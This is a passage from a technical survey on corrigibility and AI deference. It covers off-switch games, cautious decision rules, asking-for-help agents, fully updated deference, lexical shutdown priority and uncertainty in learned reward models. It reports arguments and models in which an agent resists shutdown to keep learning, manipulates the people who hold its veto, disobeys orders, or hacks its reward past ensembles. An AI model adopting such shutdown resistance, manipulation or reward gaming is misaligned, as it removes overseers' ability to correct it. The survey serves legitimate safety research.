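Most practical work on cautious reward models uses uncertainty to lower an action's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces rewards when an agent's value estimates disagree with one another or when human annotators disagree. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what people wanted. The method cut such incidents by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, with simulated annotators. It assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest, so it does not protect against errors that all the estimates share.

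Even when such a penalty works, it only makes the agent avoid the action. In the example above, a reward model using the entropic rule with β = 5 would score acting at −1.47. An agent that received only this score would reject the action, although asking about it scores 1.69 under the same rule. The penalty reduces a belief with one good and one bad possibility to a single number, and an agent that treats that number as certain has no reason to ask. For the agent to ask when it is uncertain, a designer has to keep the full belief and include asking among the options the agent scores. Hahami and colleagues mention one system that does something similar, sending cases to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain.

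### Refusing free information

Caution can also make an agent avoid free information, because an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes also gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it. Good's theorem does not rule this out, since it covers only agents that maximise expected utility. Buchak developed this point for risk-weighted expected utility, and Neth uses it against the claim that an uncertain agent will always want to learn what people prefer.

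Suppose Rob follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². A hotel is worth 3 or −10 to Alice with equal chance, and her answer about whether it is good is right 90% of the time. After a yes, Rob would be 90% sure that the hotel was good and would score booking at 0.53, so it would book. After a no, it would do nothing, which scores 0. Before Rob asks, this plan has a 0.45 probability of yielding 3, a 0.5 probability of yielding 0 and a 0.05 probability of yielding −10. Rob scores the plan at −0.37, which is worse than doing nothing, so it would rather not hear the answer. An agent that maximised expected value would value the answer at 0.85.

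Some cautious rules do not have this effect. An entropic agent ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −exp(−U/β) would, so Good's theorem still applies to it. It may prefer not to hand a decision to a fallible human, but it never refuses a free answer that it can ignore.

Ambiguity aversion can cause a similar refusal. An ambiguity-averse agent has several candidate beliefs and judges each option by its lowest expected value among them. Suppose Rob thinks a hotel has an 80% chance of being worth 2 to Alice and a 20% chance of being worth −3, so booking it has an expected value of 1. Alice replies with a gesture, but Rob isn't sure whether it means yes or no. Under one belief, Rob's reading of the gesture is right 90% of the time, and under the other it is wrong 90% of the time. Whatever gesture Rob sees, one of the beliefs gives booking an expected value of about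 −1.5, so Rob does nothing, which is worth 0. Rob can foresee this, so it books without looking at the gesture, which it values at 1.

In both examples, Rob hears the answer and then chooses for itself. As Neth points out, if the answer took effect automatically, Rob would have a reason to avoid it only if it might be wrong, so aversion to information seems to be a weaker objection to a binding off switch than it first appears. Whether an agent accepts such a switch depends on how much human error its rule can tolerate. Still, making the answer binding would not make Rob defer in either example. Obeying Alice would score −0.37 in the first, the same as listening, and −0.38 in the second.

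Designers could respond by building only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but considers it a real sacrifice. Many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and Buchak argues that rules like hers describe their preferences better than expected utility does. People might want an agent working for them to share that sensitivity.

### Pessimists that ask for help

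In some designs, pessimism leads directly to a request for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent with a mentor, who can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a large set of possible models of the world, with a probability for each, and earns rewards between 0 and 1. At each step it does the following:

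1. It takes its most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, say 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among them.
2. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
3. If the mentor would do better than the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, or if the plan's worst-case reward is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

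Under this design, the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds even if nobody knows how to describe the event, as long as a computation within certain limits could detect it.

The proof imagines a second world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs and yields no reward afterwards. As long as the event has not occurred, both worlds predict the same observations, so the evidence can't count against the second one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this world on its list, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of 0. The agent then chooses another plan or asks. Let b be the share of its belief that the agent considers, and w the prior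 probability of the imagined world. The agent causes the event without the mentor with a probability of at most

(1 − b)/w.

If w is 1%, for example, an agent that considers 99.9% of its belief has at most a 10% chance of doing so. The bound is a stricter form of Cromwell's rule, because the prior must give the disaster a probability much higher than 1 − b, not just above zero.

Where a worst-case agent in the off-switch game would shut down, this agent asks its mentor to take over, because its fallback is to hand over control and it can't switch itself off. The mentor also has a different task from the human in the off-switch game, who has to recognise that a proposal is bad. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. Their mentor only has to act as she normally would. But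 the guarantee doesn't cover disasters that she causes, and nothing in the design corrects her mistakes.

The agent also has serious practical limits. Its calculations are intractable unless its set of models is very simple, that set must include the true world, and the performance results apply only to the long run.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't use probabilities over models. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs across all rounds is the chance of never having one. The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor.

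The first result is that an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many regions that the agent can't ask about most of them, and an answer about one region is no help in the others. The agent has to guess in the regions it hasn't asked about, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

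Two assumptions make safety possible. The mentor's behaviour must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, and an action that the mentor took in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can then mostly follow a standard learning algorithm and ask the mentor when it proposes an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor shrink to zero.

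*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards when some actions are irreversible. No agent could guarantee success there without help, because if one of two untried actions leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent misery, the agent can only guess.

The number of questions in the paper's guarantee grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, that is about 530,000 questions in a million steps, ignoring constants. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to knowing exactly when a situation is too unfamiliar to handle alone. According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

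A cautious agent also needs someone to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always worth 0, and acting is worth at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. This is close to the off-switch game without the option to defer. They prove that an agent that acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss if situations can be unfamiliar enough. But an agent that abstains doesn't learn what acting would have done, so if every situation is very unfamiliar, it can do no better than abstain forever. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations. An agent that is cautious but has no mentor therefore does nothing in unfamiliar situations, where an agent with a mentor could have learned what to do.

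Current language models ask for help, but apparently not by following any of these rules. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models either answer a question alone or consult an expert for a points penalty. The models kept consulting even when answering alone would have scored higher whatever happened, which no rule that respects dominance would recommend. With a waiting penalty of 0.8 points, a model maximising its expected score would never have asked, but the seven asked between 20% and 96% of the time. Six of them asked more often with the highest waiting penalty than with none. The models asked more often when they were less confident, so their requests gave some information about their uncertainty, but a designer could not infer from them how much the models expected to gain by asking.

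## How further learning changes the incentive

The agents in the earlier examples mostly choose once, with a fixed belief. A real agent would keep learning, and whatever it learns about U from other sources reduces what it can gain from the human's decision.

Suppose an agent has no initial opinion about U and makes independent observations of it, each with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 3. After n observations, its belief is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3/√n. The table assumes the observations average 1 for every n. In the last column, the observations also share an error with a standard deviation of 1, as they might if they all came from the same biased survey.

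| Observations | Standard deviation of the belief | Expected loss L | Highest error rate at which the agent defers | L with the shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.76 | 30% | 0.82 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.5 | 0.0042 | 1 in 240 | 0.11 |
| 81 | 0.33 | 0.00013 | 1 in 7,900 | 0.097 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | none | 0.083 |

If the errors are independent, increasing the number of observations from 9 to 81 divides L by more than 600. A shared error never averages out, so L stays above 0.083 however much data the agent collects. But this lower bound supports deference only if the human has information the agent lacks. If she relies on the same biased survey, her decision can't correct the bias.

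### The exact size of the decline

An agent that updates correctly doesn't expect new evidence to change the value of deferring, because that value is an average over its belief. The evidence does raise the expected value of choosing alone, by the value of information. So, on average,

Δ after learning = Δ before learning − value of what the agent learned.

This holds for any human whose decisions depend only on U. Suppose Rob has its original belief about the hotel, from −40 to 60, and records of Alice's past bookings reveal whether U is above or below 10. Rob would book if U is above 10, where it averages 35, and do nothing otherwise. That plan is worth 17.5 on average, compared with 10 for booking without the records, so the records are worth 7.5. Δ falls from 8 to 0 if U is above 10 and to 1 if it is below, for an average of 0.5.

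If Alice errs 5% of the time, Rob's incentive to defer to her, Δ, starts at 6.7. It falls to 0.15 if the records show that U is in the lower half of its range, and to −1.75 if they show that it is in the upper half. Rob would then ask her only in the first case.

A particular discovery can still increase the incentive. For example, if an agent holds the confident belief, which ranges from −10 to 90, learning that U is at most 50 raises Δ from 0.5 to 0.83. But an agent can't expect learning to increase the incentive on average.

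### A robot that learns from orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how a robot's obedience changes as it learns a person's preferences from her orders. In each round, she orders the robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot then chooses which one to take. Each action has ten features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. Only she knows the weights.

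The simulations draw the weights and features from Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The human picks each order with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β = 2. With this β, she orders the best of the ten actions roughly half the time.

The robot does best by averaging over the weights the human might have, given her orders so far, and taking the best action under that average. By Theorem 1, this is never worse in expectation than obeying, because the robot can always follow the order. By Theorem 3, such a robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights that remains possible, so it is also best under their average.

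In the simulations, the robot obeyed a fallible human less over time. It earned more than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible. By the end, it followed only the orders that were best, which meant refusing about half of them. When the human was less rational, the robot could eventually gain more, but it learned more slowly because her orders were noisier evidence.

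How readily the robot obeys at the start depends on how it estimates the human's preferences. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and uses the preference weights that make her orders most probable. After one order, those weights make the order clearly the right choice, so the robot obeys. (The best-fitting weights grow without limit, so a designer has to cap their size.) Milli and colleagues prove that if some other robot acting on an estimate of her weights would follow the first order, this one will too.

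A robot that uses the posterior mean may refuse an order. Suppose it has two actions, is 95% sure that the first is better, and knows that the human's orders are right 90% of the time. If she orders the second action, the probability that it is better rises only to 32%, so the robot takes the first. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate takes the second, because an order for the second action is more probable if that action is better.

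Maximum likelihood is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the human's rationality parameter, β. Her choices depend only on the ratio of the weights to β, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights equally and doesn't change the robot's choice. A robot that uses the posterior mean with the wrong β gives her orders too much or too little influence relative to its prior.

Missing features are more dangerous than superfluous ones. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action the best, so a robot that sees only these two features will never follow an order to take it, even though the human may have a good reason for the order based on a third feature. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features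 obeyed more than necessary at first but still reached the maximum advantage.

The test Carey criticised looks for missing features. In the simulations, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to obey. If that share of orders was well below 100%, it kept obeying. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Carey's counterexample still applies, however.

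In these simulations, the robot is free to ignore the human's advice. If its model is right, the human benefits as it becomes less obedient, but if the model is wrong, the robot's own calculations may not reveal the error. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this decline into an objection to basing an off switch on uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has defended the argument, which runs as follows:

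1. The agent's uncertainty is about a target, which is whatever some fixed rule would infer from all the evidence about what humans want.
2. The agent would accept shutdown only if it believed that humans knew something about this target that it didn't. In that case, human behaviour is evidence about the target.
3. A capable agent can collect this evidence without letting humans switch it off.
4. Once it has the evidence, it can pursue the target better than the humans could without it.
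5. An agent that foresees all this has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. It starts on the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. Perfect success at the right goal is worth 10, a compromise between the remaining two is worth 4, and the humans would achieve 7 on their own. If the agent can only pursue one goal, compromise or shut down, shutting down is best, because pursuing either remaining goal has an expected value of only 5.

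Arbital adds another option, in which the agent avoids shutdown, studies the humans, and then pursues the goal the evidence supports. If the agent finds the right goal with probability p and a wrong goal is worth nothing, this option is worth 10p. The agent therefore resists shutdown if p is above 70%. An agent that doubts its ability to learn what people want would still accept shutdown, but greater capability would normally reduce that doubt.

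If a designer makes the target impossible to learn by observing humans, a human reaching for the switch gives the agent no information about the target, so the agent has no reason to obey. If the humans' behaviour is ambiguous because it serves both remaining goals well, a capable agent can probably serve both even better. An agent that can never resolve its uncertainty will pursue the average of the possible goals, as Russell's shortcut implies.

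Facts that only the human can supply at the time, such as whether Alice feels like going out tonight, are an exception. The agent can't settle that from her past behaviour, so it must keep asking. But it needs only her answer, so it can drop the booking when she says no and still refuse to be switched off. Neth identified this difference between listening and deferring.

### If the agent's model is right, and if it is wrong

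Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action the agent can propose. If the human might object to it, perhaps because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent has a reason to defer on that action too. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

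Yudkowsky replies that an agent will stop observing once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. The agent can foresee that point and will protect itself in the meantime so that it can act later.

Russell also argues that the agent should end up with roughly the right goal. It could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true one zero probability. Even if the prior excluded the true goal, an agent that achieved 99.9% of what people could have had would probably do far better than people working alone.

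The 99.9% measures the outcome, and a small error in a goal can still cause a large loss in the outcome. The research on over-optimisation showed that a reward model can be accurate on ordinary outputs and useless on the extreme ones that optimisation produces. Yudkowsky similarly expects that any rule anyone can currently state would lead to a goal far from human values. In his view, even a perfect rule would produce an agent that does the right thing but can't be corrected.

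Both sides accept that an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to defer, but they disagree about how good its final goal is likely to be. Uncertainty can support deference while the agent is still learning and doubts what it could find out alone. But the objection seems right that uncertainty can't protect people from an agent that has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion.

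An agent can be sure of its goal and still doubt its own competence. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defines a "settled" agent as one that doubts neither, so it sees no corrective value in a human veto and treats it purely as a drawback. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep the veto, even if it knows exactly what they want. In the terms used here, U depends on facts and execution as well as preferences, so learning the preferences alone may not reduce L to zero.

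Clark argues that a settled agent might manipulate the few people who hold the veto even if it cares about human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to destroy humanity, but if it adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a small group barely counts. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, preventing this requires the share of the population holding the veto to be at least as large as the share of its goal that the agent would gain by capturing them. If capture would gain the agent 1% of its goal, about 80 million people would need to hold the veto. Whether current systems are settled in this sense is an open question.

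### When the human has something to learn

Further learning by the human can make an agent defer more. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp of an item on a high shelf. Only the robot can detect whether the shelf is about to collapse, and only its operator knows how much she values speed and safety.

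In the example, the grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is faulty, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She would refuse only if she put that chance above about 34%. The robot knows that the shelf is faulty but thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a different type of person, who would not want to stop the grasp even on a faulty shelf. Asking carries a penalty of 100.

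If the operator ignores the fact that the robot has asked, she approves the grasp. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't ask, saves the 100 and brings the shelf down. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she learns of the fault from the question and stops the grasp. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 to a robot that has found a fault, or 96 on average before it inspects the shelf.

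With this understanding, the robot should ask whenever the probability that she would object to the collapse is above 100/840, or about 12%. This is the familiar condition that L must exceed the cost of asking. The operator's 30% estimate no longer affects the decision, because the question corrects it. In the game of Garber and colleagues, a question could also convey information, but it sometimes reduced deference.

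Without such an understanding, the operator can learn from experience. A faulty shelf causes a visible accident in 90% of attempts and a sound one never does, so she discovers the fault after 1.1 attempts on average, usually by watching the stack fall. The robot could instead ask even though it expects her to approve this time, so that she takes the warning seriously in later rounds. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the probability that she would object is above 12% divided by the discount factor, which is the weight given to the next round relative to the current one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 13%.

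The accident also depends on Tong's restriction that the robot can act or ask but can't decline. If the other type of person gained nothing from the grasp, acting on a faulty shelf would be worth −420 to the robot. An agent in the original off-switch game would then switch itself off, even if the operator ignored its questions. Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds and what happens when one action changes the situation for the next.

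### Deference that does not rely on uncertainty

Arbital suggests that, to keep deferring, an agent might have to believe its reasoning about its goal has a flaw that no update can fix. Nobody knew how to formalise such a belief. Some designers instead make deference valuable in itself, so that learning about U can't weaken it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five values, in order of priority:

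1. Deference, which scores +1 for asking the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch accessible.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects, measured by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals.
5. Doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Let w₁ to w₅ be the weights, and suppose the task score always lies between −B and B. Asking scores 2 points more than acting on the first value, while acting could gain at most 2 points on truth, 1 on reversibility and 2B on the task. The first condition on the weights is therefore

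2w₁ > 2w₃ + w₄ + 2Bw₅.

Under this and two similar conditions, the agent always asks, whatever it believes about U and however unreliable the human is. Without the limit B on the task score, a large enough score could outweigh deference. The drawback is that the agent asks even about actions it has every reason to think are safe.

Asking doesn't guarantee a good result either. The paper proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful on average and a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To guarantee a benefit, the paper assumes that the human refuses every action she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

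If the agent has to learn the five scores, the probability that it fails to ask, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the size of its errors. The paper extends this bound to agents that plan over many rounds, but only under very restrictive conditions. A safety margin, which is smaller than w₄, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights, which is larger than 4w₄, where γ is the discount factor. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one. The worry about fully updated deference concerns agents that plan much further ahead.

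Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which goes further than giving them a large weight because it relies on non-Archimedean utilities. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means that enough small gains outweigh any large one. If obeying a shutdown instruction earns a bonus of 100 and each task is worth 30, an agent gains more by disobeying when that lets it complete four tasks. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the agent could no longer tell a good task result from a bad one.

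Lexical priority instead gives each option two scores. The first records whether the agent complies with the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. The second measures how well the option accomplishes the task, and it matters only when the first scores tie. The agent therefore has no incentive to resist a shutdown instruction or to shut itself down without one, and it can still choose the best way to do its task.

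Learning the first score from examples of human preferences is risky. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns whichever outcome people preferred more often, and then always seeks shutdown or always avoids it. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the first score into the agent and having it learn only the second.

The design assumes that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, that the instruction is clear, and that the human makes no mistakes about shutdown. It also requires something that makes stopping safe, such as a pilot who can take over from an autopilot. Apart from shutdown, the agent still needs uncertainty to have a reason to defer to the human about the task.

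Strict priorities also work badly when probabilities are small. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an absolute rule against killing could stop a machine from driving at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and its effects are easier to model. Yet if the agent were even slightly unsure that it would receive or carry out the instruction, it would put reducing that doubt ahead of every task.

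In their model, the instruction arrives before the agent acts, so they don't cover an agent that prevents anyone from giving the instruction. They leave behaviour over time and how to build such a system to future work. *Core Safety Values* addresses this gap with its second value, which penalises any action that makes the off switch less likely to work. This penalty works only if the agent can predict that effect.

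## What learned reward models can say about their own uncertainty

Most of the examples so far assumed the agent's belief about U. In today's AI systems, the closest thing to such a belief is a reward model's score for an output. To support deference, the scores would need a scale on which shutdown is zero and a believable spread of uncertainty, especially on the harmful side.

### Comparisons leave out the zero

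Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response a person preferred. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that she prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. With a lead of 1, A wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3 it wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

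The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned rewards approach the true ones up to an additive constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

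Suppose a reward model scores three hotels at 4, 3 and 1. Scores of 1, 0 and −2 would predict Alice's choices between the hotels equally well, and so would −1, −2 and −4. If shutdown is worth 0, Rob should book the best hotel under the first two sets of scores and nothing under the third. Rob can't learn which set is right from further comparisons between hotels, however many he sees.

The zero point of a trained reward model may have little to do with shutdown. Eisenstein and colleagues needed several reward models to share a zero, so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair of responses that people compared. This pulls the zero towards the midpoint of those responses. A positive score then means roughly "better than the usual response to this prompt". If every available response is harmful, the least harmful one can still get a positive score.

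*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) comes closer to what is needed for an off switch. It lets labellers reject every response and sets the reward of that option to zero, so a positive reward means a response is acceptable. But the standard of acceptability varies with the prompt, and rejecting a response differs from switching off an agent. To decide whether to switch off an agent halfway through a repair, a labeller would have to compare finishing the repair with leaving it half done.

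Designers could get such comparisons from the off switch, because each time a person allows an action or stops it, she compares that action with shutdown. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' logistic model of the human, these choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with shutdown as the second option and U measured in units of β. If people allow a type of action 73% of the time, its value under this model is about β.

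These records would reveal little about the size of serious harms. At U = −7β, the logistic human stops the action 99.9% of the time, so the data barely distinguish a harm of 7β from one of 700β. A reward model could therefore predict almost perfectly which actions people would stop and still be badly wrong about L. For a related reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* recommends comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

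### Ways of adding a spread

A standard reward model gives each response a single score. The table lists the main ways of turning that score into a distribution.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Shape of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several reward models, trained from different random starting points, disagree | A few separate points |
| Dropout | One model scores the response repeatedly with random parts switched off | A few separate points |
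| Bayesian last layer | Many settings of the model's final layer fit the comparisons | Gaussian |
| Mean-variance head | The model predicts a variance along with each score | Gaussian, but for noise in people's judgements |
| Quantile model | The model predicts many quantiles of the reward | Nearly any shape |

People who use an ensemble often keep only the mean and standard deviation of its scores, which in effect replaces the individual scores with a Gaussian.

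A Bayesian last layer starts from the embedding z, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and a response. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. A Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. In a simplified version that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, the standard deviation of a reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with

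H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ means a narrower prior. The standard deviation is large when z points in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differed.

U is the difference between two rewards, so if shutdown had an embedding z₀, the standard deviation of U would be √((z − z₀)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z₀)). If no comparisons involve shutdown, the data may contain little information about the direction z − z₀. The agent's uncertainty about U would then depend mostly on λ, which the designer chose.

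*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* extends the Gaussian approach beyond the last layer. It lets the whole network's parameters vary only along a small number of directions, and updates a Gaussian over that subspace after each comparison. In simulated control tasks, its preference predictions were at least as well calibrated as those of ensembles, dropout and other Bayesian methods.

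The variance from a mean-variance head describes how much people's judgements vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that this is not the same as the agent's own ignorance.

Quantile models can represent beliefs that are skewed or have several peaks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one with a loss that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 10% quantile, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate. The method then uses held-out data to find how many intervals between neighbouring quantiles it must join to cover, say, 90% of the observed rewards, and joins the same number for new responses.

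This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, gives reliable coverage on average if new cases resemble the held-out ones. But L also depends on how bad the outcomes outside the interval are. If 5% of the probability lies below an interval that starts just above zero, L could be anything from 0 to 0.05 times the worst harm the agent considers possible.

### How good the estimates are

*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of eight lightly modified copies of a language model, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. The methods started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, but the two most compute-intensive were used only with models of up to 4 billion. The models were trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons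 and tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

Each method gives a reward and an interval around it. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The paper's ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

Two further measures concern calibration. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of a preference and how often people actually had it. The bound error applies the same idea to the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply, but counts only cases where the actual frequency falls outside a limit.

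Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. For two representative Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the bound errors were below 0.01. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher when both were trained on the 62,000 comparisons.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the language model fixed did much better with the Skywork models, which had already trained on about 26 million comparisons, than with Qwen3. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Bound error also rose sharply when the ensemble of small networks used the largest Qwen3 model.

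These are good results for predicting preferences, but decisions about deference often depend on much smaller probabilities. Suppose an action is worth 1 if it goes well and −1 if it goes badly, and the agent puts the chance of harm at 1%. It will defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the true chance of harm is 5%, it should defer to a human who errs up to 5% of the time, yet a gap of 0.04 would be a respectable result on a calibration test.

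A low bound error isn't enough to show that a reward model's uncertainty estimates are informative, because intervals wide enough to include everything would score perfectly. The tests also compare responses only with each other, so they don't measure whether a reward model can identify which responses are worse than shutdown.

Part of the miscalibration may come from the training data. Hahami and colleagues note that a 51% preference and a 99% preference become the same label, "A is better". They recommend recording how confident the judges were and training with a loss that preserves this information.

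### Five scores and three beliefs

Suppose the five members of an ensemble score an action 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 above shutdown. The mean is 1 and the estimated standard deviation is 0.316. The table shows the results of three ways of turning these scores into a belief, with a penalty of 0.001 for asking a rational human.

| Belief | Probability of harm | Expected loss L | Highest error rate at which the agent defers | Asks at a cost of 0.001? |
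|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely values | 0 | 0 | none | No |
| Gaussian | 0.08% | 0.00007 | 1 in 15,000 | No |
| Student-t with four degrees of freedom | 2.2% | 0.0096 | 0.9% | Yes |

The error rates in the table leave out the cost of asking.

The Student-t belief treats the true value as a sixth draw from the distribution that produced the five members' scores. The agent has to estimate that distribution's mean and standard deviation. Estimating the mean uses one of the five degrees of freedom, leaving four, and widens the belief's scale from 0.316 to 0.316 × √(1 + 1/5), or 0.346.

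The Gaussian belief does not account for error in the estimated standard deviation. If the true standard deviation were twice the estimate, the Gaussian L would be 0.015, more than 200 times as large.

All three beliefs depend on the zero being in the right place. If shutdown belongs at 1.0 on the members' scale instead of 0, even the five separate values give L = 0.12, twelve times the Student-t figure in the table. So the agent can lose more by misplacing the zero than by choosing the wrong shape.

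The Student-t belief also assumes that the true reward resembles one more member of the ensemble. This would overstate the uncertainty if the members made independent errors, because their average would be more accurate than any one of them. It could greatly understate the uncertainty if they all made the same errors.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five pretrained language models five separate times. The pretrained models differed only in their random starting points and in the sample of text they saw. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. Among the largest models for one summarisation task, for example, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

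Reward models disagreed much more when choosing the best of many outputs. For both summaries and chatbot replies, two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. An agent can treat this disagreement as a sign that a high score is doubtful. Ensembles of models with different pretraining also selected better outputs than single models did.

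But the ensembles did not prevent five forms of reward hacking. About 8% of the human-judged chatbot replies contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the chatbot's replies did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble scored the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves outputs far from the training data, where the members all make the same extrapolation errors.

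Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among an ensemble's members cannot reveal an error they all share. Each member's score is the true quality plus an error. Adding any amount h to the true quality and subtracting h from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged, so an agent cannot tell from the scores whether h is zero or enormous.

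The proof also allows a calculation. If J members have errors with variance s² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while the members' estimated variance around their own mean is only s²(1 − ρ) on average. Afrin and Shihab found that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

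The table applies these formulas to the five scores from the earlier example, treating the errors as Gaussian.

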